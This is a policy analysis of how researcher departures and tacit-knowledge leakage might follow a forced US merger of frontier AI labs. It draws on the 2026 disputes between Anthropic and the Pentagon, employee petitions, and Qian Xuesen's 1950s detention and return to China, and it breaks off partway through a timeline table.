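# Researcher departures and knowledge leakage when a state forces AI labs to merge

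## What a forced merger of AI labs is and what researchers could take out of one

Forced consolidation means that a government compels competing private AI labs to merge into one project under its supervision. It would involve the frontier labs, the few organisations able to build the most capable AI models. In the United States these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Such a merger is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The comparison is loose because no private bomb industry existed in 1942, whereas a merger of AI labs would take over companies that already have products, investors and thousands of employees.

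A state that forces AI labs to merge can order their chips, buildings and files into a single project. It has much less power over researchers, who can refuse to work there and who keep what they know when they leave. Some might join startups or open-source groups, which publish their models for anyone to run, and others might move to labs abroad. A merger meant to protect a national lead could then shorten it. Rivals already learn a good deal from published papers and their own experiments, so the size of this effect depends on how much departing researchers could add.

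### Who wants a single project, and what it would take

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for something of this kind, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to run such a project without disaster and takes no position on whether it would be wise. One of the paper's seven proposed safeguards is a formal channel for dissent, with a representative to keep the dissenter anonymous. This would at least give an unhappy researcher something to try before resigning, though none of the seven deals with keeping staff.

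Hastings-Woodhouse also outlines a legal route through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. By using the second power on AI chips, a president could make the government's project the only one with enough of them to train a frontier model, without any company having to change owners. Whether the courts would allow this is contested, especially without Congress's agreement.

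Other writers want public ownership for reasons that have little to do with China. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose it as a rescue if investors abandon the two companies. They say the state should turn the companies' research side into something like the national laboratories and run their data centres like a water or power utility. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants outright expropriation and suggests "$20 and bus fare" for the owners. Adam Thierer opposes all of these proposals in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every technological revolution brings calls for central management and that the country should reject them this time too.

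Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, criticize a national project on different grounds. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they grant that such a project could install safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, but they rate its risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high, and would prefer an international halt. One question they leave open is how the project would bring in the other developers.

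Some of the difficulty of merging labs is mundane, because they have built their models in different ways and an improvement that depends on one lab's design may not fit another's. Security would change researchers' daily work more than these technical differences. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends clearance-like systems for AI labs even outside classified government programmes, and a merged project would presumably need something stricter. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, points out that a meaningful share of lab staff hold visas or dual citizenship. Some people might therefore leave a merged project because its security rules excluded them, even if they had no objection to it.

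Pay is the other obvious source of discontent. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service, and they say employees who dislike that "can go elsewhere", provided the remaining private labs can still afford them. Full consolidation would leave no private frontier labs in the country, so employees who left would have to change their line of work, join a company too small to train a frontier model, or go to another country.

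By early December 2026 the US government had intervened in AI several times without moving towards a merger. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its model Mythos, apparently because it was worried about hacking, though Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says it had no specific authority to insist. In June it ordered the company to suspend access to two newer models for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic announced that it would disable them for everyone, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). The Commerce Department's reviews of new models were still voluntary in October, according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). That month President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence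 (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock, and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In mid-November the administration was planning to name more than two dozen separate companies "national champions" and help them sell abroad, according to Stan's *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (2026), which if anything points away from a merger.

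### What a lab runs on

A frontier lab needs people, compute, data, model weights and methods. A leaver, meaning anyone who quits a lab or state programme, can take much more of some of these than of others.

Researchers who leave a lab cannot take its compute, meaning the AI chips and everything that keeps them running, including buildings, grid connections and gas turbines. jhallard, who worked for some years on the technical side of a frontier lab, puts the labs' commitments to buy compute at billions or tens of billions of dollars. Departing researchers therefore have to find an employer that already has some.

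Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can leave only as a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is too much to memorise but fits on a small drive. Theft of weights is a serious danger, but it is a different event from a resignation. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that preventing theft by a well-resourced state may be impossible without government help. Schneier and Sanders note that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. A file of weights also teaches its new owner rather little about how to make the next model.

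Researchers who leave can remember where a lab's training data came from, how the lab cleaned it and which mixture worked, but the training sets themselves are files far too large to memorize. Users also generate a daily stream of corrections and preferences, which labs feed back into training. Departing researchers can't redirect that stream, because it goes to whoever has the users.

Researchers who leave can carry methods in their heads, such as how to arrange the network, in what order to train it, how to predict a large model's performance from small trials, and how to test the result. A good engineer who understands the idea behind a method can rewrite its code without the original files.

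Researchers take methods with them when they leave, but their value to a lab may also depend on the team around them. jhallard holds that a handful of specific researchers can separate a leading lab from a middling one, and also that the leading labs depend on a chemistry between particular colleagues that nobody can specify. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but in jhallard's judgement it still had not rejoined the leaders by early 2026. If that reading is right, a departure can hurt the old lab much more than it helps the new one.

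### Tacit knowledge and algorithmic secrets

Methods themselves come in two forms, and they leak differently.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to state the rule she follows, and memorising that rule would not teach a beginner to ride. Tacit knowledge, in the sense that matters for AI labs, is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down in full.

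The sociologist Harry Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory he studied had managed to copy a new kind of laser from written sources alone. In 1970 Canadian defence scientists had announced the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Several British laboratories tried to copy it, and Collins interviewed the people involved. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built a working one. Contact with a go-between who knew the design but had never built one did not help, and some groups failed even with good contacts. One reason was that even the experts did not know which details mattered. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and some builders had made it short by copying a layout, without knowing that its length mattered.

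The equivalent in AI is judgement about experiments. A training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so a lab can run only a few large ones and must choose which ideas to test. Small trials help, but a trick that works on a small model may fail on a big one, and experienced researchers develop a feel for which ones will work at scale. They also get better at diagnosing failures. jhallard describes runs that look unremarkable, then disappoint, and need intricate analysis before anyone understands why. The cause might be bad data, a rounding error or a setting changed a month earlier. A person who has seen twenty such failures knows where to look first, but probably could not write a manual that taught a newcomer to do the same.

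An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training cheaper or models better and that somebody could state in words or code, such as a way to filter data or a formula for scoring a model's answers during training. A researcher can pass one on in a single conversation. Researchers who leave can also reveal what failed. Telling a rival "we spent four months on that and it does not work" may save the rival four months, if the rival believes it.

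Departures affect secrets and tacit knowledge differently. A secret can leak through a hacked laptop or a careless conversation as easily as through a resignation, and a rival may discover the same idea independently. Preventing any one kind of leak therefore protects secrets less than it seems to. Barnett and Scher list the protection of algorithmic secrets among their open research questions. Tacit knowledge rarely leaves a lab except with the people who hold it, so a resignation creates a risk of leakage that would otherwise be small. Its dependence on people also makes it slow to transfer, and a rival with plenty of chips can acquire much of it by running its own experiments, including failed ones. jhallard remarks that a government cannot seize tacit knowledge from a lab. By the same reasoning, a foreign lab cannot acquire it simply by hiring one researcher.

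### From an objection to lost time

The argument that a forced merger would leak knowledge has five links:

1. Staff object to the merger, or to the terms that come with it.
2. Some of them quit.
3. Some of those who quit go to a rival, when they could have retired, taught or changed trade.
4. The rival can use what they know, which usually means that it has compute and colleagues good enough to act on it.
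5. The rival gains time that it would not have gained otherwise.

If, for illustration, half the staff object, a fifth of the objectors quit and a tenth of those who quit join a foreign rival, one employee in a hundred ends up there. In a project with 2,000 researchers that is 20 people, and the risk depends on who they are. jhallard observes that the researchers who matter most tend to have the most options and the least need of a salary, since many are already worth tens of millions of dollars. If so, averages over the whole workforce understate the risk. One person is also enough to leak an algorithmic secret, and others who repeat it later add nothing.

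Marginal leakage is how much sooner a rival gains a capability because of departures than it otherwise would have. This gain in time is the part that public debate most often leaves out. If a foreign lab would have worked out a training method in eight months, but does so in five with a departing researcher's help, the marginal leakage is three months. If the lab would have needed only one month to work out the method through independent replication, using public information and its own work, the researcher saves it at most a month, however closely the old lab guarded the method.

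The size of the American lead sets a rough ceiling on what a rival could gain from departing researchers. jhallard put the lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, and Schneier and Sanders, writing in August, put it at a few months over both Chinese and open-source competitors. A rival seven months behind cannot gain more than about seven months on anything the leaders can already do. The ceiling does not apply to later discoveries, since a gifted researcher who leaves might help the rival find things that nobody has found yet. American researchers already change employers freely, so only the departures that the merger itself causes should be counted as its effect.

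### Three views of what coercion would do

jhallard thinks that coercion would largely defeat itself. The essay followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 and extends it into an invented scenario, offered as a thought experiment. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, then the latest one, and then forces the lab to retrain the model so that it stops refusing military requests. Staff work a little less hard. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably alignment researchers, whose job is to make models behave as intended and whose work the order has overridden. Their teams need reorganising, investors start to price in political risk, and the government has to underwrite the lab's debts. In return it demands board seats and classified work. Employees who came for the money now leave as well. The state ends up in control of a lab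 that is no longer at the frontier, which has moved to domestic competitors, to foreign labs or into open source.

This account of how a lab could lose its edge is persuasive in its details, and its author has worked in a lab. It is incomplete as an argument about leakage, because most of the damage it describes is to the lab itself, through slower work and lost funding, and would occur even if everyone who left also quit AI. The scenario also concerns a single lab, whose staff can move to a competitor. A merger of all the labs would remove that option, which might keep some people in their jobs for want of an alternative while pushing the most determined further away.

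*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how merging projects would affect security. Forethought expects that a single project would make theft harder but also more attractive. The intuitive case for one project is that fewer security systems could fail and the government would lend its best protection. But a more tempting target might draw serious attacks earlier, and some kinds of exposure grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to penetrate than a few small ones. The government could also impose strict security on several labs without merging them. On balance, Forethought thinks a single project would be more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to persist and the strongest motive. It tentatively concludes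 that centralisation is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, and stresses how unsure it is.

Forethought is concerned with the theft of weights and does not consider staff who quit. Its reasoning also applies to them, except that a merger could increase what each of them knows. An OpenAI researcher today knows OpenAI's methods, but in a merged project might also learn Anthropic's and Google's, and could leave a year later with the best of all three. Managers could prevent this by keeping teams apart, but they would lose much of the benefit of merging. People who resign on the day the merger is announced would take only their own lab's methods.

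A third group expects the state to gain control without any merger. Forethought argues that heavy government involvement is very likely but need not mean combining the labs into one project, since the government could use defence contracts and public-private partnerships instead. Transformer quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describing the White House's intervention over Mythos as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A government that can decide who uses a model may see little reason to own the company that made it, particularly when one of the labs is part of Google and would be very hard to separate.

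jhallard allows for a patient version of this. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and a lab that depends on 15 executives and a great deal of software is far easier to direct than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. Automation would change the leakage problem too. The more of the skill that resides in the models, the less of it anyone can carry out in their head, although a leaver with access to a good open model could also rebuild faster than before.

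Gradual government control would presumably provoke fewer resignations than a merger, and researchers who did resign could still find work at another American lab. Some would still leave. In jhallard's scenario, the first senior researchers resign over a single forced retraining of a model, before the government takes any board seats.

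## The 2026 disputes between AI labs and the US government: would researchers leave?

jhallard built that scenario on a real quarrel, which is also the nearest available test of how lab staff react when the state leans on their employers. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with compulsion unless it dropped two limits on the military use of its model, Claude. Hundreds of people at rival labs signed letters of protest. Very few resigned, at least in public, and a much-reported resignation from Anthropic that September was over the company's own safety practices.

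### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept that wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the later court opinion.

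According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials at that meeting threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut its products out of military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use Claude without the company's consent.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security. His objection was fairly narrow. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but he thought current models were too unreliable to run them.

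The Pentagon carried out the first threat but not the second. Hegseth approved the supply-chain designation on 3 March, and three days later his chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Rival companies had already begun to accept the terms Anthropic had refused. OpenAI reached its own deal within hours of the talks collapsing, and xAI signed as well. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google agreed in late April to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language.

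Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal designations. In August a federal judge in California found one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse expects the full court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

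While the lawsuits went on, the White House took a larger role than the Pentagon had sought. By mid-July it was deciding which outside organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the labs had previously made themselves, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but people familiar with it told CNBC that it is not.

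The government punished a supplier and then began to screen the labs' customers, which falls well short of a takeover. It did not order anyone at Anthropic to retrain Claude for a purpose they opposed, and such an order is what triggers the departures in jhallard's scenario.

### What staff signed

The main protest letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came from employees of Google and OpenAI. They asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Lee (2026) counted 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI on 27 February. A day later the figures were 573 and 93, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. By 10 March the total had reached nearly 900, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).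 It later approached 1,000.

More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask that Google adopt Anthropic's two limits, according to The Decoder. Dean then joined more than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. When news of Google's classified deal leaked in April, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and by early May about 1,000 had signed.

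The largest petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), addressed a different issue, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. On 28 July, 1,134 people at AI companies had signed it, and the count later rose to 1,171. A copy of the list made on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

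The signers were a small share of each company's staff. Google has about 187,000 employees, so its 573 signers in February were 0.3 per cent of them. Most of those employees don't work on AI research, however. Google DeepMind employs several thousand people, and the share among those who build the models was surely higher. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so its 533 signers were roughly a tenth of the company. They include a recruiter and an account executive, so the share among researchers may differ.

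Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. About half of the early signers of the February letter withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, while fewer than a quarter of those who signed the July petition did. The February signers were opposing contracts that their own employers were negotiating, whereas Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July petition and both companies endorsed it. An employee who signs a petition that the chief executive has also signed risks very little, so it would be a mistake to read that signature as a threat to quit.

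### Who resigned

One person, Caitlin Kalinowski, is on record as having left OpenAI over its Pentagon deal. She had led hardware and robotics there since November 2024, and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Nolan named no new employer for her. Her job suggests that she knew more about robots than about training language models, so even a move to a rival might have revealed little about frontier models.

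The illustration in the previous section assumed that a fifth of those who object to a merger would quit. The visible rate in this dispute was far lower, at one resignation against nearly 900 signatures, or about 0.1 per cent. It rises to about one per cent if only OpenAI's 93 signers of 28 February are counted. Both figures are probably too low, since people also leave quietly or give another reason, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to approach a fifth.

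People often confuse two other sets of departures with this one. Several safety researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-February. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported their departures on the 16th, eight days before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the ultimatum can't have caused them.

The other is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, on 8 September. He said that the industry was developing AI irresponsibly and underestimating what it could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon had earlier moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "playing with our lives". He then left the industry, according to Digital Journal's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that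 the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger stayed, although both men had signed the July petition. Two researchers at the same company thus publicly stated a shared objection but made opposite decisions about their jobs, which suggests that it is hard to predict departures from researchers' opinions.

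### Google's Project Maven protest

Employee protest had worked much better in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the Pentagon lost little as a result of the protest.

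Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, and its leaders answered the 2026 letter by telling staff that the company "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the outcome differed from 2018 partly because layoffs have weakened employees' bargaining position. She said Google also learned from 2018 and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes it harder to organise. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the new deal.

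The Maven resignations are also weak evidence about leakage. Those who left were protesting one project at a company with many others. Good engineers could find work almost anywhere in Silicon Valley that year, so they had no need to look abroad.

### Objections to a use, to a company and to the state

People who say that "AI researchers would never work for the government" are treating three different complaints as one, and a merger would affect each differently.

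Most of the February signers, like Kalinowski, objected to particular military uses, and many of them might accept military work in general. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it offered to keep supplying the Pentagon with the two limits in place. A state that wanted to keep such people in a single project could write those limits into the project's founding rules. If the project ran on "any lawful use" terms instead, they would have the same reason to leave as they do now, but no other American lab to go to.

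Coxon objected to how his employers behaved. The DeepMind researcher who complained that Google had made its deal "in the dark" was also objecting, in part, to how Google behaved. Whether a merger would satisfy such critics depends on how the new managers behave. A single project could end the race between American companies, which is a large part of what worries these critics. But it would also be more secretive than any company, and Google's staff were already angry at learning about a contract from a leak.

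It is hard to find lab employees who object to state supervision as such. The court brief comes closest, with its signers warning that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness in science and industry. But they were objecting to arbitrary punishment, which someone could do while favouring strict regulation.

The July petition's signers responded to the general situation by asking for more government involvement, less than two weeks after the news that the White House was choosing who could use new models. As Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask for a pause now. They wanted the government to help make one possible later, because no company or country dares to slow down alone.

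The 1,134 signers supported an international effort to develop tools, and they might not accept a merger that made the government their employer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The signers' reaction would also depend heavily on the merger's purpose. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it, so he might welcome a single project meant to do that. The project that Congress's advisers proposed in 2024 was meant to reach AGI first, and I expect it would repel many of the signers.

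### Bargaining from inside and working more slowly

In 2026, researchers got more by resisting from inside the labs than by quitting. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described how a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, but OpenAI attributed its positions to how fast its own technology is advancing. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to make peace with the Pentagon.

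OpenAI faced the same pressure over its military contract. After protests from staff and a customer boycott, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not.

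This influence has limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The influence also depends on competition, because executives listen to researchers whom another lab would readily hire. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to retain top talent. The head of a single project would have less reason to worry about losing researchers, but would still need their skills.

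The other response is to stay and do less. jhallard expects this to come before any resignation and to be almost invisible. People work fewer late nights, send slower and more formal messages, and write documents to protect themselves where they would once have just acted. In the scenario, the lab delivers the retrained model but takes twice as long as usual. Managers can require attendance but not the 80-hour weeks that labs have come to rely on.

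The events of 2026 don't test this prediction, because no lab had to do work that its staff had refused. If it is right, the slowdown could do about as much harm as leakage. Even if no researchers went abroad, a project that ran at four-fifths of its former speed for a year would lose about two and a half months of progress, or about a third of a seven-month lead.

### What keeps researchers in place

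Money keeps many employees at their labs, mostly through unvested shares. Employees gain ownership of these shares in stages, typically over several years, and forfeit the rest if they leave early. Pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Curi, so they can lose a very large sum by leaving. But the shares give these researchers only a weak reason to stay, because they have also negotiated favourable vesting schedules, and those who joined early may already own more than they could spend.

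A forced merger would interfere with this arrangement. Confiscation of the kind Ackerman proposes would make unvested shares worthless, removing the main financial reason to stay. A government that bought the companies instead could pay the staff at once, but they would then be rich and free to leave. Paying them in instalments, on condition that they kept working, would keep them for a few years and would probably be the cheapest way to retain them.

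Some reasons to stay at a lab have little to do with money. A visa that depends on an employer keeps some foreign researchers in their jobs, though those who leave anyway may have to leave the country. Researchers also want to work with particular colleagues, and someone who resigns alone loses all of them, unlike a group that resigns together. Anthropic began with a group resignation in 2021, when senior staff left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. Researchers who want to work on the largest models need a lab's compute, which only a few employers in the world can offer.

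A rival frontier lab can weaken all these ties by replacing the forfeited shares, sponsoring the visa and supplying the chips. California makes such moves easier by refusing to enforce noncompete agreements. However, as research becomes more automated, labs need fewer people and departures do them less harm.

### What would change in a merger

Few employees resigned in 2026, partly because the Pentagon punished a lab whose leaders resisted. Anthropic's employees could oppose the government by staying in their jobs, and OpenAI and Google employees who disliked their companies' deals could apply to Anthropic. Neither group had to choose between a job they objected to and leaving frontier AI work, but a merger would force that choice on everyone at once.

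Coxon's career is one small example of what might follow. He moved from one American lab to another while he still thought one of them acceptable, and left the field when he had lost faith in both. For a government worried about leakage, that outcome is harmless. People who object to AI development on safety grounds have a reason not to speed it up elsewhere, but someone who objects only to working for the Pentagon, or to a civil service salary, might well take a job in London, Paris or Beijing.

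A merger would also provoke researchers far more than a contract would. If each of four merged labs lost as many senior people as the one in jhallard's scenario, the project would have lost 12 to 16 of them by the end of its first month. That estimate rests on one former insider's judgement, but it is not absurd given that one executive resigned in 2026 over a deal her own company had chosen to sign.

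## Qian Xuesen, Oppenheimer and the security purges of the 1950s

The staff who signed letters in 2026 could choose whether to leave, but in the early 1950s the American government forced a number of scientists out of secret work by withdrawing their security clearances. One was the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's missile research. People still cite him as the standard example of a country driving its own experts to a rival, though historians disagree about how much difference he made. Several other scientists forced out in the same purges, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, contributed nothing to any rival's weapons.

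### Qian's career in America

Qian, whose name appears as Tsien Hsue-shen in American documents of the time, was studying railway engineering in Shanghai when he saw Japanese aircraft bomb the city, and he switched to aviation. He arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a fellowship in 1935, then moved to Caltech, where he took his doctorate in 1939 under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. He then helped von Kármán set up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, ran its propulsion section and played a key part in the first American missiles, as the historian Zuoyue Wang (2000) recounts in a review of Iris Chang's biography of Qian, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995).

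In 1945 the Army Air Forces made Qian a temporary colonel and sent him to inspect Germany's V-2 rockets and question their designer, Wernher von Braun. By 1949 he held a prestigious chair at Caltech. He was still a Chinese citizen but applied for American citizenship that year, so he was presumably planning to stay.

In June 1950 the FBI told Qian that it suspected him of being a Communist, claiming that he had attended Party meetings and that his name was on a Party list. He denied membership, but the government revoked his clearance anyway. Shocked and humiliated, according to Wang, he decided to go home to China, but the government ordered him not to leave. Immigration officers then arrested him, alleging that he had hidden his Party membership when he re-entered the country in 1947. According to Qi's *Qian Xuesen*, they held him for more than ten days at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles.

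The immigration service wanted to deport Qian, while the military and the State Department insisted that he was too valuable to send to a Communist country. The government ordered his deportation but suspended the order, and for almost five years it forbade him to leave. He kept his post at Caltech and in 1954 published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on automatic control that drew on no secret work.

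### The ban on departing scientists

Well over a hundred other Chinese scientists and engineers were under orders to stay. About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists won the civil war in 1949, and the US government at first wanted them to go back. *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (Wang, 2010) quotes a State Department official who said in October 1949 that it would be good for both peoples if as many as possible returned. The first large federal grant for stranded students required them to pledge to go home, according to the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy's *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (1956). The United States Delegation to the Geneva Conference (1954) counted about 1,000 who left in 1949 and 1950.

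The Korean War reversed this policy. In September 1951, 21 students boarded the liner President Cleveland for China, and when it stopped at Honolulu, immigration officers kept nine of them from reboarding. A letter from the officers threatened them with fines of $5,000 or up to five years in prison if they tried to leave the country. The physicist Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already given this reasoning in a 1950 speech in which, according to *Troubling the Water*, he described scientists as assets of war to be "stockpiled" and "rationed".

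The American negotiator at Geneva, Johnson (1955, *Despatch 2 from Geneva*), explained to his Chinese counterpart that the United States had no exit permits, so the government had to issue a separate restraining order against each person it wanted to keep. In 1952 an interdepartmental committee recommended that a research board at the Defense Department decide whose training made them dangerous to release. People under an order could travel within the country and take any job they were offered, but had to report their address and occupation every three months.

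Between 1951 and May 1954, 434 Chinese students applied to leave. The government let 314 go and refused 120. Other counts of those held are higher. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 694 to Geneva* put the number at 129 in September 1955, the Committee on Educational Interchange Policy counted about 150 orders, and Xia (2021), in *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*, gives roughly 175. Some of these counts probably include every order ever issued, and others only the people still under an order.

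Surprisingly few of those the government had held left once they could. It lifted the orders in stages between the summer of 1954 and August 1955. That month, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 354 from Geneva*, China's envoy complained that 44 of 76 students whom the Americans had listed as free to go had not come home. By the end of 1955, only 39 of those held had left.

Americans who worked with the students told the committee that some had applied in the hope of being refused, because a refusal satisfied the Communists and let the students stay. Others had found jobs and settled during the wait. The Delegation of the People's Republic of China said in a June 1954 press release that many more wanted to return but did not dare apply.

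On the committee's figures, the ban kept about three-quarters of the people it covered in the United States, at least until the end of 1955. It was much less successful at targeting people whose knowledge posed a security risk. Drumright, a State Department official, wrote in *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States* in May 1954 that very few if any of the people being held back were of such unusual scientific stature that their work in China would endanger American security. Deng Jiaxian, who became one of the main architects of China's nuclear weapons, took his doctorate in nuclear physics at Purdue in 1950 and sailed home that year, before the ban began.

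### The Geneva talks and Qian's departure

The United States stopped detaining Chinese students mainly because China was holding Americans. Some of the Americans had been in prison for three or four years, and their families, churches and Congress were pressing the State Department to get them out. Drumright argued that detaining the students made this harder because it let Beijing accuse the United States of the same offence. The attorney general would review the students' cases only if the department promised to trade them one for one for American prisoners, which Drumright thought morally and legally dubious.

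In May 1954 officials recommended a stricter test, under which the government would hold a person only if his return "would substantially injure defense" (Dulles, 1954, *Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference*). But Secretary of State Dulles asked the British diplomat carrying messages to China to make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" of releasing the others (Dulles, 1954).

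The Defense Department's first informal review, in June 1954, identified Qian as the one person who could not leave the United States. The U.S. State Department's *Secretary of State to the United States Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1954) added that "he no longer wishes to leave". If so, he had changed his mind by the following summer. He had written to Chen Shutong, a senior member of China's legislature, and Chinese negotiators cited his letter as proof that students still could not get home, according to a cable from the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955).

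China released 11 American airmen on 31 July 1955, and ambassadors from the two countries opened talks in Geneva the next day. The United States revoked Qian's restraining order on 3 August, more than four months after lifting the last of the other such orders, according to *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (Hoover, 1955). On 10 September the ambassadors announced that civilians on both sides could go home. Qian had booked passage from Los Angeles for 17 September on the President Cleveland, the ship from which officers had removed the nine students in 1951.

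Wang says that American officials let Qian and the students go in order to exchange them for Americans in Chinese hands. Washington denied any such bargain. Officials planned to tell reporters that the government had rescinded the orders before the talks began, but by their own dates it rescinded Qian's two days after the talks opened. The timing doesn't prove that anyone traded him for the airmen, and China had other reasons to be generous. Xia shows that its leaders hoped the talks would lead to diplomatic recognition.

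### What Qian added to China's missiles

Eleven years after Qian's return, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. The main steps towards it were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1956 | Qian urges China's military leaders to set up a body to run a defence aerospace industry |
| September 1956 | The Soviet Union agrees to sell China two R-1 missiles, copies of the German V-2 |
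| October 1957 | Moscow promises help with nuclear weapons, missiles and aircraft |
| January 1958 | Two Soviet R-2 missiles, with twice the R-1's range, arrive with technical drawings |
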